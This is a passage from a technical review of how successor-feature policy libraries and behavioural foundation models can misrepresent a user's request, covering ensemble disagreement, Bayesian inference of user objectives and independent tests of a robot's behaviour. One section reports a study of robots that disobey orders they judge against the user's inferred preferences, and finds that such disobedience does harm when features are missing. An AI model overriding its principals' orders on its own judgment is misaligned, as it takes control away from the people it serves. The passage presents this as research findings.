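Suppose three copies predict 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 discounted tile trips. For a user with a tile weight of −0.5, the values are −0.90, −0.95 and −1.00, and their standard deviation is 0.04. For a user with a weight of −2, the standard deviation is 0.16. Neither calculation requires further training.

Forward-backward models need an extra precaution. Their forward network serves as the successor features, and their backward network supplies the features that convert a reward into a task vector. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* that the two networks are not unique. Rotating the forward vectors and making the matching change to the backward ones leaves every prediction the same, so two complete models could have very different vectors and still make the same predictions. To avoid this,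 they train several forward networks with a single shared backward network.

Copies can disagree about features and still agree on value. Suppose one copy predicts 5 tile trips and 1 carpet trip, and another predicts 1 and 5. Their value estimates match for a user who minds both equally, but differ greatly for a user who minds only the tiles. In one trained model of a maze, the spread in the forward vectors explained only 18% of the variance in the spread in value, so a warning should use the spread in value.

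Armengol Urpí and colleagues used the spread to decide what the agent should practise. Every 100 steps, the agent compared a sample of task vectors and followed the one whose value estimates differed most across the copies. Across 15 tasks in five simulated domains, with ten training runs each, this method needed less experience than practising random task vectors. The advantage was smaller in the easier domains, such as a running cheetah. These results suggest that a high spread points to missing data, because collecting data there helped. But the researchers did not check whether a high spread on a particular request predicts a poor policy, which a warning would require.

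The spread in each action's value can also mislead, because the agent's choice depends only on which action has the higher value. Suppose one copy values the tiles at −0.5 and the carpet at −0.7, while another values them at −0.9 and −1.1. The copies disagree about both values, but both choose the tiles. The difference between the two values is 0.2 in each copy, so the spread of the difference is zero, and this spread is the more useful measure. The share of copies that choose each action is even simpler.

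Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, prove that how errors vary together also matters for exploration. They consider an agent that draws a random value for every action and takes the action with the highest value. If it draws the values independently, and the actions in each state look equally good on average, its chance of carrying out any particular sequence of L actions is at most 1 in 2ᴸ, regardless of how widely each action's values are spread. For ten actions, that is less than one in a thousand.

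### Why GPI favours overestimated policies

GPI follows whichever policy has the highest estimated value, which is a problem when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose three policies, A, B and C, recommend different actions in some state, and all three have a true value of 0. A's estimate is exact, B's is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or too low, and C's is equally likely to be 1 too high or too low.

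| Errors | Probability | Highest estimate | Policy that GPI follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C too high | 1/2 | 1 | C |
| C too low, B too high | 1/4 | 0.2 | B |
| Both too low | 1/4 | 0 | A |

Each policy's estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is too high by 0.55 on average. Half the time, GPI follows C, the policy whose value estimate is least certain. This does no harm if the policies are equally good. But if C's true value is −0.5, its estimate is either 0.5 or −1.5, so GPI still follows it half the time, which lowers the value obtained by 0.25 on average.

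A larger library makes this worse. With ten policies as noisy as C and independent errors, the chance that at least one estimate is too high by 1 is 99.9%. Noisy values also mean that adding a policy can weaken the guarantee, which never happens when the values are exact. The ε in the guarantee of Barreto and colleagues must be at least as large as the largest error in any policy's values. Adding C to a library of A and B raises ε from 0.2 to 1, which raises the penalty from 4 to 20 when γ is 0.9, even if C is never the best choice.

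Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, analyse a similar problem for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. An agent that trusts its estimates may need data about every policy, including bad ones, to be sure of choosing well. They propose pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best in the worst world consistent with the data.

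A policy library could approximate this by subtracting the typical error from each estimate before taking the maximum. With C worth −0.5, the adjusted estimates are 0 for A, 0 or −0.4 for B, and −0.5 or −2.5 for C, so the agent never follows C. However, the agent may also pass over a good policy because it has little data about that policy. The subtraction also requires an estimate of how large the errors are. The spread of an ensemble can provide one, but it can be too small if the copies make the same mistakes.

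### Overestimation from poor data

One such shared mistake can arise during training. Each update to a network's values uses an estimate of the next action's value, and the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. That action may not appear in the data, in which case nothing corrects the estimate if it is too high. Taking the maximum therefore favours overestimates in training as well as in GPI. This can happen in every copy of an ensemble, so averaging the copies doesn't remove the bias, and the spread among them may understate it.

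Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, found this problem in forward-backward models. On a set of maze tasks, the predicted values rose as the training data became scarcer or worse, while the actual returns stayed low. Comparing predicted and actual returns would have revealed the problem, but ranking the models by their predictions alone would have put the worst ones first.

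In one demonstration, the researchers removed every leftward action from the maze data. The remaining records were still enough to reach two goals. The standard model overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A conservative version, trained with a penalty on high values for actions outside the data, reached both. The penalty covers randomly drawn task vectors, so it applies to all future requests, not just one task.

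They then compared the methods on 17 tasks in four simulated domains, using three datasets that differed in how well they covered each domain. One conservative version lowers the predicted values of unrecorded actions, while the other lowers the predicted number of visits to future states after such actions. The table shows interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

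| Training data | Standard model | Conservative about visits | Conservative about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps from each dataset | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |

The penalty raised scores by up to half on the small datasets but made little difference on the full ones. We would expect this if unrecorded actions caused the trouble, because larger datasets leave fewer actions unrecorded. Jeen's later thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same diagnosis. But a conservative model still returns a policy for every request and doesn't mark any as doubtful. Conservatism also can't replace missing information, and all the forward-backward models did poorly when the 100,000 steps came from random actions.

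### Agreement on the wrong reward

The spread of an ensemble reflects only error in estimating the value of the fitted reward φ·w. It doesn't show whether φ·w is the reward the user asked for. If three copies have learned perfectly from plenty of data, they will assign the same value to the robot's trip over the tiles, even if φ·w is the wrong reward.

| Time of trip | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | True value for the user |
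|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Night | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The spread is zero, and every copy is wrong by 0.5 on every trip. More data or more copies wouldn't change this, because all the copies use the same features and the same task vector.

No choice of threshold can fix this either. Suppose a second user minds the tiles equally at all hours, but only half as much as the first user does at night. With the carpet at 0.7, both users have the task vector (−0.5, −0.7), so the ensemble produces the same numbers for both. The robot takes the tiles every time, which is ideal for the second user but leaves the first user 0.3 worse off every night. Any check whose only information about the request is its task vector will give the same result for both users.

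*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes the general statistical problem. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, is incomplete if the analyst ignores the possibility that none of the candidate models is right. Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on the loss that includes both estimation error and misfit, and an ensemble over successor features can help only with the estimation error.

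It might seem that the system should be uncertain about the task vector as well. Janz and colleagues do this with Bayesian linear regression, which produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. If the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the value of an action has mean ψ·μ and variance

ψᵀΣψ, with Σ = (I/θ + Σₜ φₜφₜᵀ/β)⁻¹

where θ is the variance of the weights before any data arrive, β is the assumed variance of the noise in the rewards, and the sum Σₜ runs over the recorded steps. Like the confidence region in OpTI-BFM, this variance doesn't depend on the observed rewards, so a poor fit can't widen it. With θ = 1, β = 0.01 and 100 trips in each corridor, the value of the tiles is −0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true values, 0 and −1, are both 50 standard deviations away.

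The method works well for exploration, its intended purpose. On 49 Atari games, its median score was 2.09 times the human level, compared with 1.60 for Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of value networks. On a difficult tree-shaped problem, Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation to do nearly as well. But in the Atari experiments, the network learned its features while learning to predict the game's reward, so training could adapt the features to that reward. A policy library has to fit each new request with features it already has. The method may also underestimate uncertainty because it uses a single estimate of how the environment behaves, as Janz and colleagues warn.

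Standard zero-shot methods keep even less uncertainty about the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* observes that they act on a single estimate, for instance by going to where the estimated reward is highest and staying there if possible. That plan is best only if the estimate is certain and the agent cannot adjust its policy later.

### Would separate features help?

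Disagreement doesn't reveal this error in forward-backward models either, because they too can express only a limited family of rewards. Armengol Urpí and colleagues share one backward network among their copies of the model, which makes the forward networks comparable but also gives every copy the same projection of the reward.

Training separate features for each copy doesn't necessarily help. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* notes that the values a library recovers depend only on the span of its features. Suppose one copy describes the tiles as (1, 0) and the carpet as (0, 1), while another uses (1, 1) and (1, −1). The second copy fits weights of −0.6 and 0.1, but both copies still give −0.5 for the tiles and −0.7 for the carpet, because neither copy's features include the time.

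Copies disagree about a poorly fitted request only if their spans differ. If a third copy had separate features for tiles by day and tiles at night, it would value a night trip over the tiles at −1, and the spread in values would show that the other two had lost part of the request. A designer could encourage such differences by giving the copies different sensor readings or different ways of learning features. Each copy would then need its own regression, and the system could compare only the final values, because the task vectors would no longer mean the same thing across copies. This would take much more computation than adding forward networks to a single model, and it would still fail if no copy's features tracked the time of day.

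Nearly identical features could also raise the spread, because they can require very large weights, which amplify any errors in the successor features. An ensemble might therefore flag a request even though the features can express it exactly.

### When the environment changes

When the floor or the layout changes, the successor features themselves are wrong. An ensemble can reveal this error only if its copies disagree, which depends on what they learned and the assumptions built into them.

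Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021), in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, model successor features with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a variance at every point. They treat successor features from old environments as noisy measurements of the ones in the new environment. The variance for a new state and action x is

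σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK*⁻¹k

where k(x, x) is the variance before any data arrive, the vector k records how similar x is to each earlier observation, and the matrix K* records how similar those observations are to each other, with noise added. Observations from old environments get extra noise to allow for the change.

The researchers set the extra variance to 0.1 and the ordinary measurement variance to 0.01. If the initial variance is 1, a single observation of x leaves a standard deviation of 0.31 in the old environment and 0.10 in the new one. These values are sensible, but 100 old observations of x would leave only 0.03, because the formula treats the extra noise as independent each time, so it averages out. A real change affects all the old observations in the same direction. If it shifted the true successor feature by 0.5, the estimate would be off by about 0.5 despite its standard deviation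 of 0.03. New observations that contradict the old ones wouldn't raise the variance, because the variance formula doesn't include the observed values.

Abdolshah and colleagues also prove that, if their model of the noise is right, the value error stays below a multiple of σ(x) with high probability. For a 10 × 10 maze with four actions, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the multiple is about 6.8. They tested the method on mazes with moved obstacles and goals, on balancing a pole whose length had grown from 0.5 to 3 metres, and on collecting objects in a grid where 5% of moves had become random. After 1,000 steps of adaptation, the method did better than two other ways of adjusting successor features in all three tests. But the agent acted on the predictions alone, so the experiments didn't test whether the variance works as a warning.

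Training on many environments can hide a change altogether. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward model on mazes where the positions of the doors varied and the agent couldn't observe the layout directly. Suppose the left door is open in half of the mazes and the right door in the other half. A model trained on both learns that either door leads to the goal half the time, which is wrong in every maze. An ensemble trained on the same mixture could agree on this average, as the copies in the corridor agreed on −0.5.

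The researchers did find a visible symptom when they drew random task vectors, kept the state and the goal fixed, and recorded which action each vector's policy preferred. Most vectors agreed on the action in models trained on one layout, but not in the model trained on a mixture. Disagreement among different policies is usually harmless, but it was informative here because the layout made one action clearly best. The same tally would mean little in an open room.

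The solution adds a network that reads a short history of movements, without rewards, and infers which kind of environment the agent is in. In the best cases, returns were twice those of the baselines, including in environments that were not in the training data. The tests used 20 unseen layouts for each of two kinds of maze, and four unseen wind conditions for a simulated ant.

Nikulski and colleagues measured how wrong a library's values can be when the environment changes but the task vector is correct. They tested a standard network on a small grid with 620 combinations of movement probability and step reward. The network had no input describing the dynamics, and its values were wrong by 0.131 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.069. They supplied the true reward weights, so the error doesn't include any misfit in the reward.

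### Has anyone tested disagreement on out-of-span rewards?

The closest study is *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), whose method needs only one trained agent. The agent first predicts the value of a state directly. It then simulates one step with its own model and adds the reward it predicts for that step to the value it predicts for the resulting state. It repeats this with two steps, three steps, and so on. The standard deviation of these predictions is the warning signal. The study measured this signal on levels from training and on unseen levels, which change what the agent sees. A new reward in a familiar building changes the task instead, and could leave the signal unchanged.

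None of these studies tests whether disagreement detects an out-of-span reward. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether ensemble spread detects unfamiliar tasks in a policy library, though one may exist.

A useful test could draw pairs of requests with the same task vector, one in the span of the features and one outside it, and measure how much the user loses on each. Copies that share their features must give the same spread for both requests, so the test would need copies with separate features, or networks that learn the value of the requested reward directly, as the residual critic does. It would also need to vary the amount of training data independently of the misfit, because missing data could cause a high spread even when the features fit the request exactly.

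## How can a system notice that the user wants something it has no way to represent?

All the checks so far need a request that the system can calculate with, usually a reward for each recorded state. Most people won't supply one. The user in the corridor example is more likely to say "no noise at night", push the robot towards the carpet, or take the controls and drive it there. The system then has to infer a reward, and it can only infer one that its features can express. The projection residual doesn't help, because there is no stated reward to compare with the fitted one.

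### How a belief can become certain and wrong

The usual method is Bayesian inference. The system lists the objectives the user might have, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that make the user's behaviour more likely.

Suppose the robot considers two objectives. In the first, the user minds the carpet, so each carpet trip has a penalty of 1 and each tile trip a penalty of 0. In the second, the user minds the tiles and the penalties are reversed. The user drives the robot on ten trips, seven by day over the tiles and three at night over the carpet. Neither objective is right, because this user minds the tiles only at night.

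Suppose also that the robot expects people to take the route their objective favours 73% of the time. Each tile trip then multiplies the odds that the user minds the carpet by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each carpet trip divides them by the same amount. After ten trips, the odds are 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. After 100 trips in the same proportions, they exceed 10¹⁷ to 1, even though the objective of avoiding carpet gets three trips in every ten wrong.

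Probabilities over a fixed list of objectives have to add up to 1, so they only rank the objectives against each other. If every objective explains the user's behaviour badly, the least bad one still gets nearly all the probability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping a full probability distribution instead of a single best guess doesn't solve this, because the distribution leaves no room for "none of these".

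### Situational confidence

Their solution is to estimate how well the objectives explain the user at the same time as estimating which objective is right. They assume that people choose cheaper actions more often, with a probability of

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−βC_θ(u)) / Σ exp(−βC_θ(u′))

where u is what the user did, C_θ(u) is its cost under the objective θ, and the sum runs over everything the user could have done. If β is 0, the user acts at random. As β grows, the user picks the cheapest action more and more reliably. With costs of 0 and 1, a β of 1 gives the 73% used above.

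Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with θ and call it situational confidence. If some objective explains the behaviour well, a high β fits best under that objective. If the right objective is missing, the user's actions look close to random under all the others, so only low values of β fit.

In the corridor, suppose the robot allows β to be 0.1, 1 or 10 and starts with equal belief in all six combinations of objective and β. For "minds the carpet" with β = 1, the probability of the ten trips is 0.731⁷ × 0.269³ = 0.0022. Dividing by the total for all six combinations, 0.0042, gives a belief of 52% in that combination. The table also shows the result for a different user, who does mind the carpet and takes the tiles on all ten trips.

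| Objective | β | Belief after 7 tile trips by day and 3 carpet trips at night | Belief after 10 tile trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the carpet | 0.1 | 28% | 0.2% |
| Minds the carpet | 1 | 52% | 4% |
| Minds the carpet | 10 | 0% | 96% |
| Minds the tiles | 0.1 | 19% | 0.1% |
| Minds the tiles | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Minds the tiles | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The system issues a warning if the most likely β is below a threshold for every objective. With a threshold of 3, the robot would issue one for the user who minds noise at night, because the most likely β is 1 under one objective and 0.1 under the other. It would not issue one for the user who minds the carpet.

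The belief that the first user minds the carpet has also dropped, from 98% to 80%, but the drop doesn't last. After 100 trips in the same proportions, that belief is above 99.9% even with β included in the inference, while the most likely β is still 1. A warning therefore has to depend on β rather than on the system's confidence in the objective.

Values of β are comparable only if every objective's weights have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Bobu and colleagues fix the length at 1, so β in effect includes the length the weights would otherwise have had. Behavioural foundation models discard this length when they rescale their task vectors. Even with the length fixed, no single threshold works in every case, so Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated examples.

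### Demonstrations with a robot arm

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. Each person moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features measured how fast the arm moved, how far the cup was from the table and how close it came to the laptop. Since the arm could follow any number of paths, the researchers estimated the sum in the formula from a sample of 1,500 paths. They considered 19 ways of weighting the features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

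| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right objective for 10 of the 12 | Right objective, with a β of about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every objective | Low confidence, more clearly |
| The same, with the person in a different position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" for some, low confidence for others | Lower confidence than in a well-explained case |
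| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right objective, with reasonably high confidence |

The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third case, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit them well but was wrong. This error is more dangerous for a policy library because the robot would avoid laptops with high confidence and nothing would trigger a warning. The same thing would happen in the corridor if the user drove the robot only at night. "Minds the tiles" would explain ten carpet trips perfectly, and the robot would then take unnecessary detours during the day.

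The fourth case could cause a false alarm. Under the robot's feature, the best path drops the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked like poor attempts at an objective that the robot did have. More demonstrations helped in this case and, to some extent, in the third.

### Corrections during a task

A user can also correct a robot while it is working. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and someone pushes its arm away from her body and happens to lower it too. If the robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, ordinary learning would treat the push as a request to lower the cup.

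A robot that responds to pushes has to estimate β almost immediately, which leaves no time to compare every objective. The faster method compares the user's push u with u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions the user can push in, and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. In a simplified example with k = 2 and λ = 1, someone pushes the arm down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4. If height is the only feature, the downward push alone would have had the same effect, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06. The large sideways push suggests that the user wanted something other than a change in height. With a sideways force of only 0.5, β̂ is 4, and a change in height explains the push well.

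The researchers collected single pushes from 12 people and calculated β̂ as if the robot had different subsets of the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct, and stayed close to zero when it didn't. The researchers then used these data to convert β̂ into a probability that one of the robot's features explains the push. The robot learns less from a push when this probability is lower.

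Twelve participants then tried the method on the real arm. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot could represent the feature that the participant had to correct, and in the other it couldn't. Everyone did all four tasks with both the new method and a standard one that learned fully from every push. Before each task, participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, so that they would all aim for the same result.

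| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the features of the actual and ideal paths | No significant difference between methods | Smaller with the new method (p = 0.001) |
| How far the learned weights wandered | No significant difference | Less with the new method (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. That makes sense, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing. A robot that lacks a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

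This study first appeared in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which covered only corrections. The later paper reports the same statistics, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The sample was also small, with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. The pushes used to calibrate the method involved the same kinds of features as the final tasks, so it's unclear how well the calibration would carry over to other kinds of features.

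### Clumsy users and flexible robots

The corridor calculation used only the number of trips over each surface. A clumsy user who minds the carpet but takes the wrong turn on three trips in ten would produce the same table as the user who minds noise at night. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can confuse a missing objective with noise in the user's input, and that it can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people make choices.

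The timing of the apparent mistakes could help separate the two explanations. If a clumsy user made three mistakes at random in ten trips, the chance of all three falling on the only three night trips would be 1 in 120. To check for such a pattern, the system has to group the trips by hour, as with the residuals of a stated reward.

The limit that Bobu and colleagues consider more fundamental is that the more objectives a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to explain any particular input, even if the right one is missing. Even a robot with only two objectives can explain any single trip perfectly. A robot can give a warning only after it receives inputs that no single objective can explain together, and one with hundreds of learned features may need a great many of them. The demonstrations also have to be varied, since a thousand night trips would reveal no more than ten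 would.

### Handing back control

A robot can use the same kind of estimate to decide when to stop helping. In shared autonomy, a user steers a robot, which infers the user's goal and adjusts the movement to help. If the user has a goal that the robot can't represent, these adjustments move the robot towards the wrong place.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, calculate a separate β for each goal or skill on the robot's list. The calculation starts with the cost of the user's path so far, adds the cost of the best way to finish from there, and subtracts the cost of the best complete path. The result is the excess cost, which measures how far the user has strayed from a good path to that goal. After t steps with k directions of movement,

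β̂ = tk / (2 × excess cost)

In practice, adding a constant to the excess cost keeps the estimate finite when the user's path is perfect. The user's share of control is 1/β̂, or all of it if β̂ is below 1. After ten steps on a flat floor, where k is 2, an excess cost of 2 gives a β̂ of 5, so the user has 20% of the control and the robot has 80%. An excess cost of 40 gives a β̂ of 0.25, so the user has full control.

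When a simulated arm was steered straight towards a goal missing from its list, β̂ stayed low for all the listed goals, so the user would have kept full control. The ordinary probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, and a robot that relied on it would have taken full control. If a path has a probability of one in a billion under one of two listed goals and one in a trillion under the other, ordinary inference assigns the first goal a probability of 99.9%.

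Eleven people then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. They moved it to a goal on the robot's list, moved it to a goal not on the list, and poured from a cup, a skill the robot didn't have. On the last two tasks, Zurek and colleagues' method led to less effort and less error than a standard method that always helped with the most likely goal. It provided almost no help, so it performed about as well as no assistance. On the listed goal, the two methods did about equally well, and both did better than no assistance.

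On one measure, the standard method seemed to do better, moving the arm more efficiently during pouring. But the researchers noticed that this efficient path took the cup to the wrong goal and prevented people from pouring.

Participants rated every method poorly on the unlisted tasks, even when the robot withdrew its help, until they had given five demonstrations of each task and the robot had learned it. The researchers also warn that the robot could mistake an extremely clumsy user with a familiar goal for someone doing something new, and withdraw its help from a person who needs it.

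### Orders that no preference explains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers the user's preferences from a series of orders instead of demonstrations, then acts on them, even if that means disobeying the latest order. If people sometimes give bad orders and the robot has the right features, the best such robot outperforms one that always obeys. But in simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed.

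A robot can detect missing features by following every order for a trial period and checking whether it would have obeyed each one if that order were its only evidence. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the weights that best fit a single order, with a generous limit on their size, would disobey only if no weights could make the order the best choice. If the robot would have disobeyed a noticeable share of the orders, it probably lacks a feature, so it continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

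In the corridor building, suppose a third route runs half over tiles and half over carpet, so its features are (0.5, 0.5). Whatever the weights are, one of the other two routes is at least as good. If the user orders the mixed route, that is therefore evidence that they care about something else, perhaps a stop at the reception desk. One such order is enough to raise this doubt, whereas estimating β took several trips.

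But the test would never detect the user who minds noise at night. The robot can explain "take the tiles" as coming from someone who minds the carpet, and "take the carpet" as coming from someone who minds the tiles, so the conflict appears only when it considers the two orders together. The test is most useful when the robot has many options and few features. With ten options and one feature, only the options with the highest and lowest values can be best, so the robot can't explain an order for any of the other eight.

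Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot more features than it seems to need. In their simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still outperformed blind obedience. Extra features let the robot explain more orders, so a missing feature does less harm because the robot has fewer reasons to disobey. But the missing feature also becomes harder to notice, a drawback of rich hypothesis spaces that Bobu and colleagues warn about.

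### From words to behaviour

A user can name an objective directly in words, but the system still has to turn those words into a task vector before a policy library can use them. "No noise at night" doesn't specify when night begins, how long a detour is acceptable or whether the user wants a strict ban, so the system has to fill in these details. If it mistakenly penalises noise at all hours, the robot's two features fit that reward perfectly. The residual is zero because the system left the time of day out of the reward before fitting it.

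Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, describe a system that skips the stated reward. It works in three steps:

1. A video model generates a short clip of the behaviour that the text describes.
2. For each frame of the clip, the system finds the most similar frame in the agent's recorded experience. An image model converts both into lists of numbers, and the system picks the recorded frame whose list points in the most similar direction.
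3. The system averages the library's features over the matched states, uses the average as the task vector and runs the corresponding policy from a behavioural foundation model.

This takes about 25 seconds and no further training, while the closest competitor trained for three to five hours on each request.

The second step always returns a frame because it takes the best match, however poor. The third step returns a policy for any average. The researchers rely on a person to spot failures by watching the generated clip and looking at the matched frames. They note that the clip can reveal a failure before the agent moves. This is an advantage over a bare task vector, which nobody can read. They also tried a faster version that converts the text directly into a task vector, without producing a clip to check. On one simulated body, the faster version beat a baseline in 66% of comparisons,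 against 91% for the full system.

Each step can lose part of the request. The video model was small and failed on prompts such as "kick" and "raise hand while standing in place". The matching step sometimes responded to the background instead of the body, and it confused the head and legs of a simulated walker because they look almost alike.

A minimum similarity, below which the system would reject the match, could catch a clip unlike anything in the agent's experience. But in the failures just described, the image model found a close resemblance in the wrong respect, so the similarity could well have been high. A threshold also couldn't detect an error in the clip itself. If the clip shows the wrong behaviour and the agent has done exactly that before, the similarity will be high.

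Averaging in the third step discards the order of events. "Letters first, then cups" and "cups first, then letters" would produce the same task vector if their clips had the same matched frames in a different order. For "tiles by day, carpet at night", a perfect clip might show one trip of each kind. The robot's features for these trips, (1, 0) and (0, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5), so the robot ranks the corridors equally at every hour. A silent clip also can't show that one floor is noisier than the other.

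The results don't show how often such losses occur. Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 text prompts on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. A language model compared each method's videos with a baseline's and chose the better match for the prompt. RLZero won 83% of these comparisons and its closest competitor won 77%. A win means only that the model judged the video a better match than the baseline's, which could be a low standard. The second measure scored how well the agent reproduced the matched frames, so it couldn't detect errors in the clip or the matching.

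The system also accepts existing videos in place of text, such as one of a cat doing a handstand. A simulated humanoid imitated the cat, and the judge preferred the result to a competing method's in all five runs. The result is impressive, but it also shows how readily such a system replaces a request with the nearest thing its body can do. Whether the user wanted a humanoid handstand depends on why they chose a video of a cat.

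Other methods use the similarity between the text and each recorded image as a reward. Because this reward is stated explicitly, the checks on how well it fits the features apply again, but they would miss anything lost in turning the text into a reward. In the same comparisons, agents trained on image or video rewards of this kind won 40% to 51% of the time.

### Checking whether a word had any effect

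Language allows an easy test that demonstrations do not, although none of these studies tried it. The designer changes one word in the request and compares the resulting task vectors. If "no noise at night" and "no noise by day" produce the same vector, the system has not represented the time of day, and the designer can tell which word was not captured. The test doesn't require moving the robot or writing down the intended reward.

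A video model may produce a slightly different clip each time, so the designer would also need to run the same sentence several times to see how much the vector varies by chance. A larger difference shows that the word had some effect, but the effect could still be the wrong one. For instance, the word "night" might produce darker clips, which match recorded frames from a dim stretch of the tiled corridor, and the task vector would then change in a way that makes the robot prefer the tiles.

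## How can the result be checked against what the user asked for?

Changing one word of a request shows whether the word affects the task vector, but not whether the robot will do what the user wants. To find that out, somebody has to compare the robot's behaviour with the request in simulation, while the robot is working, or after it has finished. The check needs evidence that the library doesn't use, or it will miss whatever the library missed.

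### A check that shares the library's blind spot

In the corridor example, with the carpet at 0.7, the robot takes the tiles at every hour. Here are four checks on a single trip at 23:10.

| Check | Expected | Recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor log against the plan | Tiles | Tiles | Pass |
| Return under the fitted reward | −0.5 | −0.5 | Pass |
| Load at the far end of the building | Yes | Yes | Pass |
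| No tiles at night | No tile trips after 22:00 | One | Fail |

The first two checks depend only on which corridor the robot took, so, like the library, they can't distinguish a night trip from a day trip. The third check doesn't use the route. The fourth adds only the time of the trip, which is enough to reveal the problem.

A check's independence depends on the information it uses, not on who wrote the software. A new checker written from scratch by a second team would also pass the trip if it read the same corridor log. Similarly, if the robot's clock is twelve hours out, a checker that reads it will approve noisy nights that a checker using the building's clock would reject.

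The reward and the test can also contain the same mistake. If a language model writes both and treats midnight as the start of night, the trip at 23:10 passes the test. A designer can reduce this risk by assigning the tests to a person or model that didn't write the reward, and by having them written from the user's own words before anyone computes a task vector.

### From a request to a list of tests

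Suppose the full request is "take the post to the far end, make no noise at night and don't get in people's way". A designer might break it down like this.

| Part of the request | Test | Evidence | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the post to the far end | The post is on the far desk | A camera over the desk | Damaged letters |
| Make no noise | Sound stays below 45 decibels | A microphone in each corridor | Noise in the hall |
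| At night | The noise test applies from 22:00 to 06:00 | The building's clock | Someone asleep at noon |
| Don't get in people's way | None | Complaints, if anyone makes them | Most of it |

"No tiles at night" was a stand-in for "no noise at night". If workers have taken up the carpet, the robot can rattle over bare concrete and still pass the tile test, but the microphone will pick up the noise. A robot with soft wheels might fail the tile test even though it crosses the tiles silently. Where a sensor allows it, a test should therefore measure the outcome the user cares about instead of the behavior that usually produces it.

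A ban also needs a second test. With the carpet at 0.3, the robot always takes the carpet, so it passes "no tiles at night" but makes pointless detours during the day. A robot that never left its charger would pass too. Adding the test "takes the short route by day" catches the detours.

With the carpet at 1.2, the tile test fails the best trip under the stated reward, so either the reward or the test must misrepresent what the user wants. The penalty for noise may be too low for someone who wanted a ban, or the test may be too strict for someone who would accept some noise to avoid a very long delay. Only the user can say which, but finding the conflict is useful because it can reveal a mistake in the stated reward. The projection residual can't reveal such a mistake because it is calculated on the assumption that the stated reward is correct.

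The last part of the request has no test. The designer should keep it on the list and mark it as unchecked, because passing the other three tests doesn't show that the policy meets the whole request. The untested part is also a likely place for an error in the library, since a property that is hard to test is often hard to measure as a feature, and both the tests and the features may omit it.

### Checking a simulated run

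The designer can run the tests on a simulation of the composite policy before the robot moves. In the corridor example, one simulated trip by day and one at night are enough to expose the problem, as long as the designer varies every condition the request mentions.

The library's successor features can't serve as the simulator, because they predict only the features. The simulator has to track everything that the tests use, including the time.

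When outcomes are random, the number of runs also matters. If 300 simulated night trips contain no violation, the chance of a violation on any one trip is below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bound applies only to the simulator. If the simulator still includes the carpet but the building no longer has it, the real robot will be noisy despite the simulated result, so somebody also has to watch the real run.

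### Monitoring a run in progress

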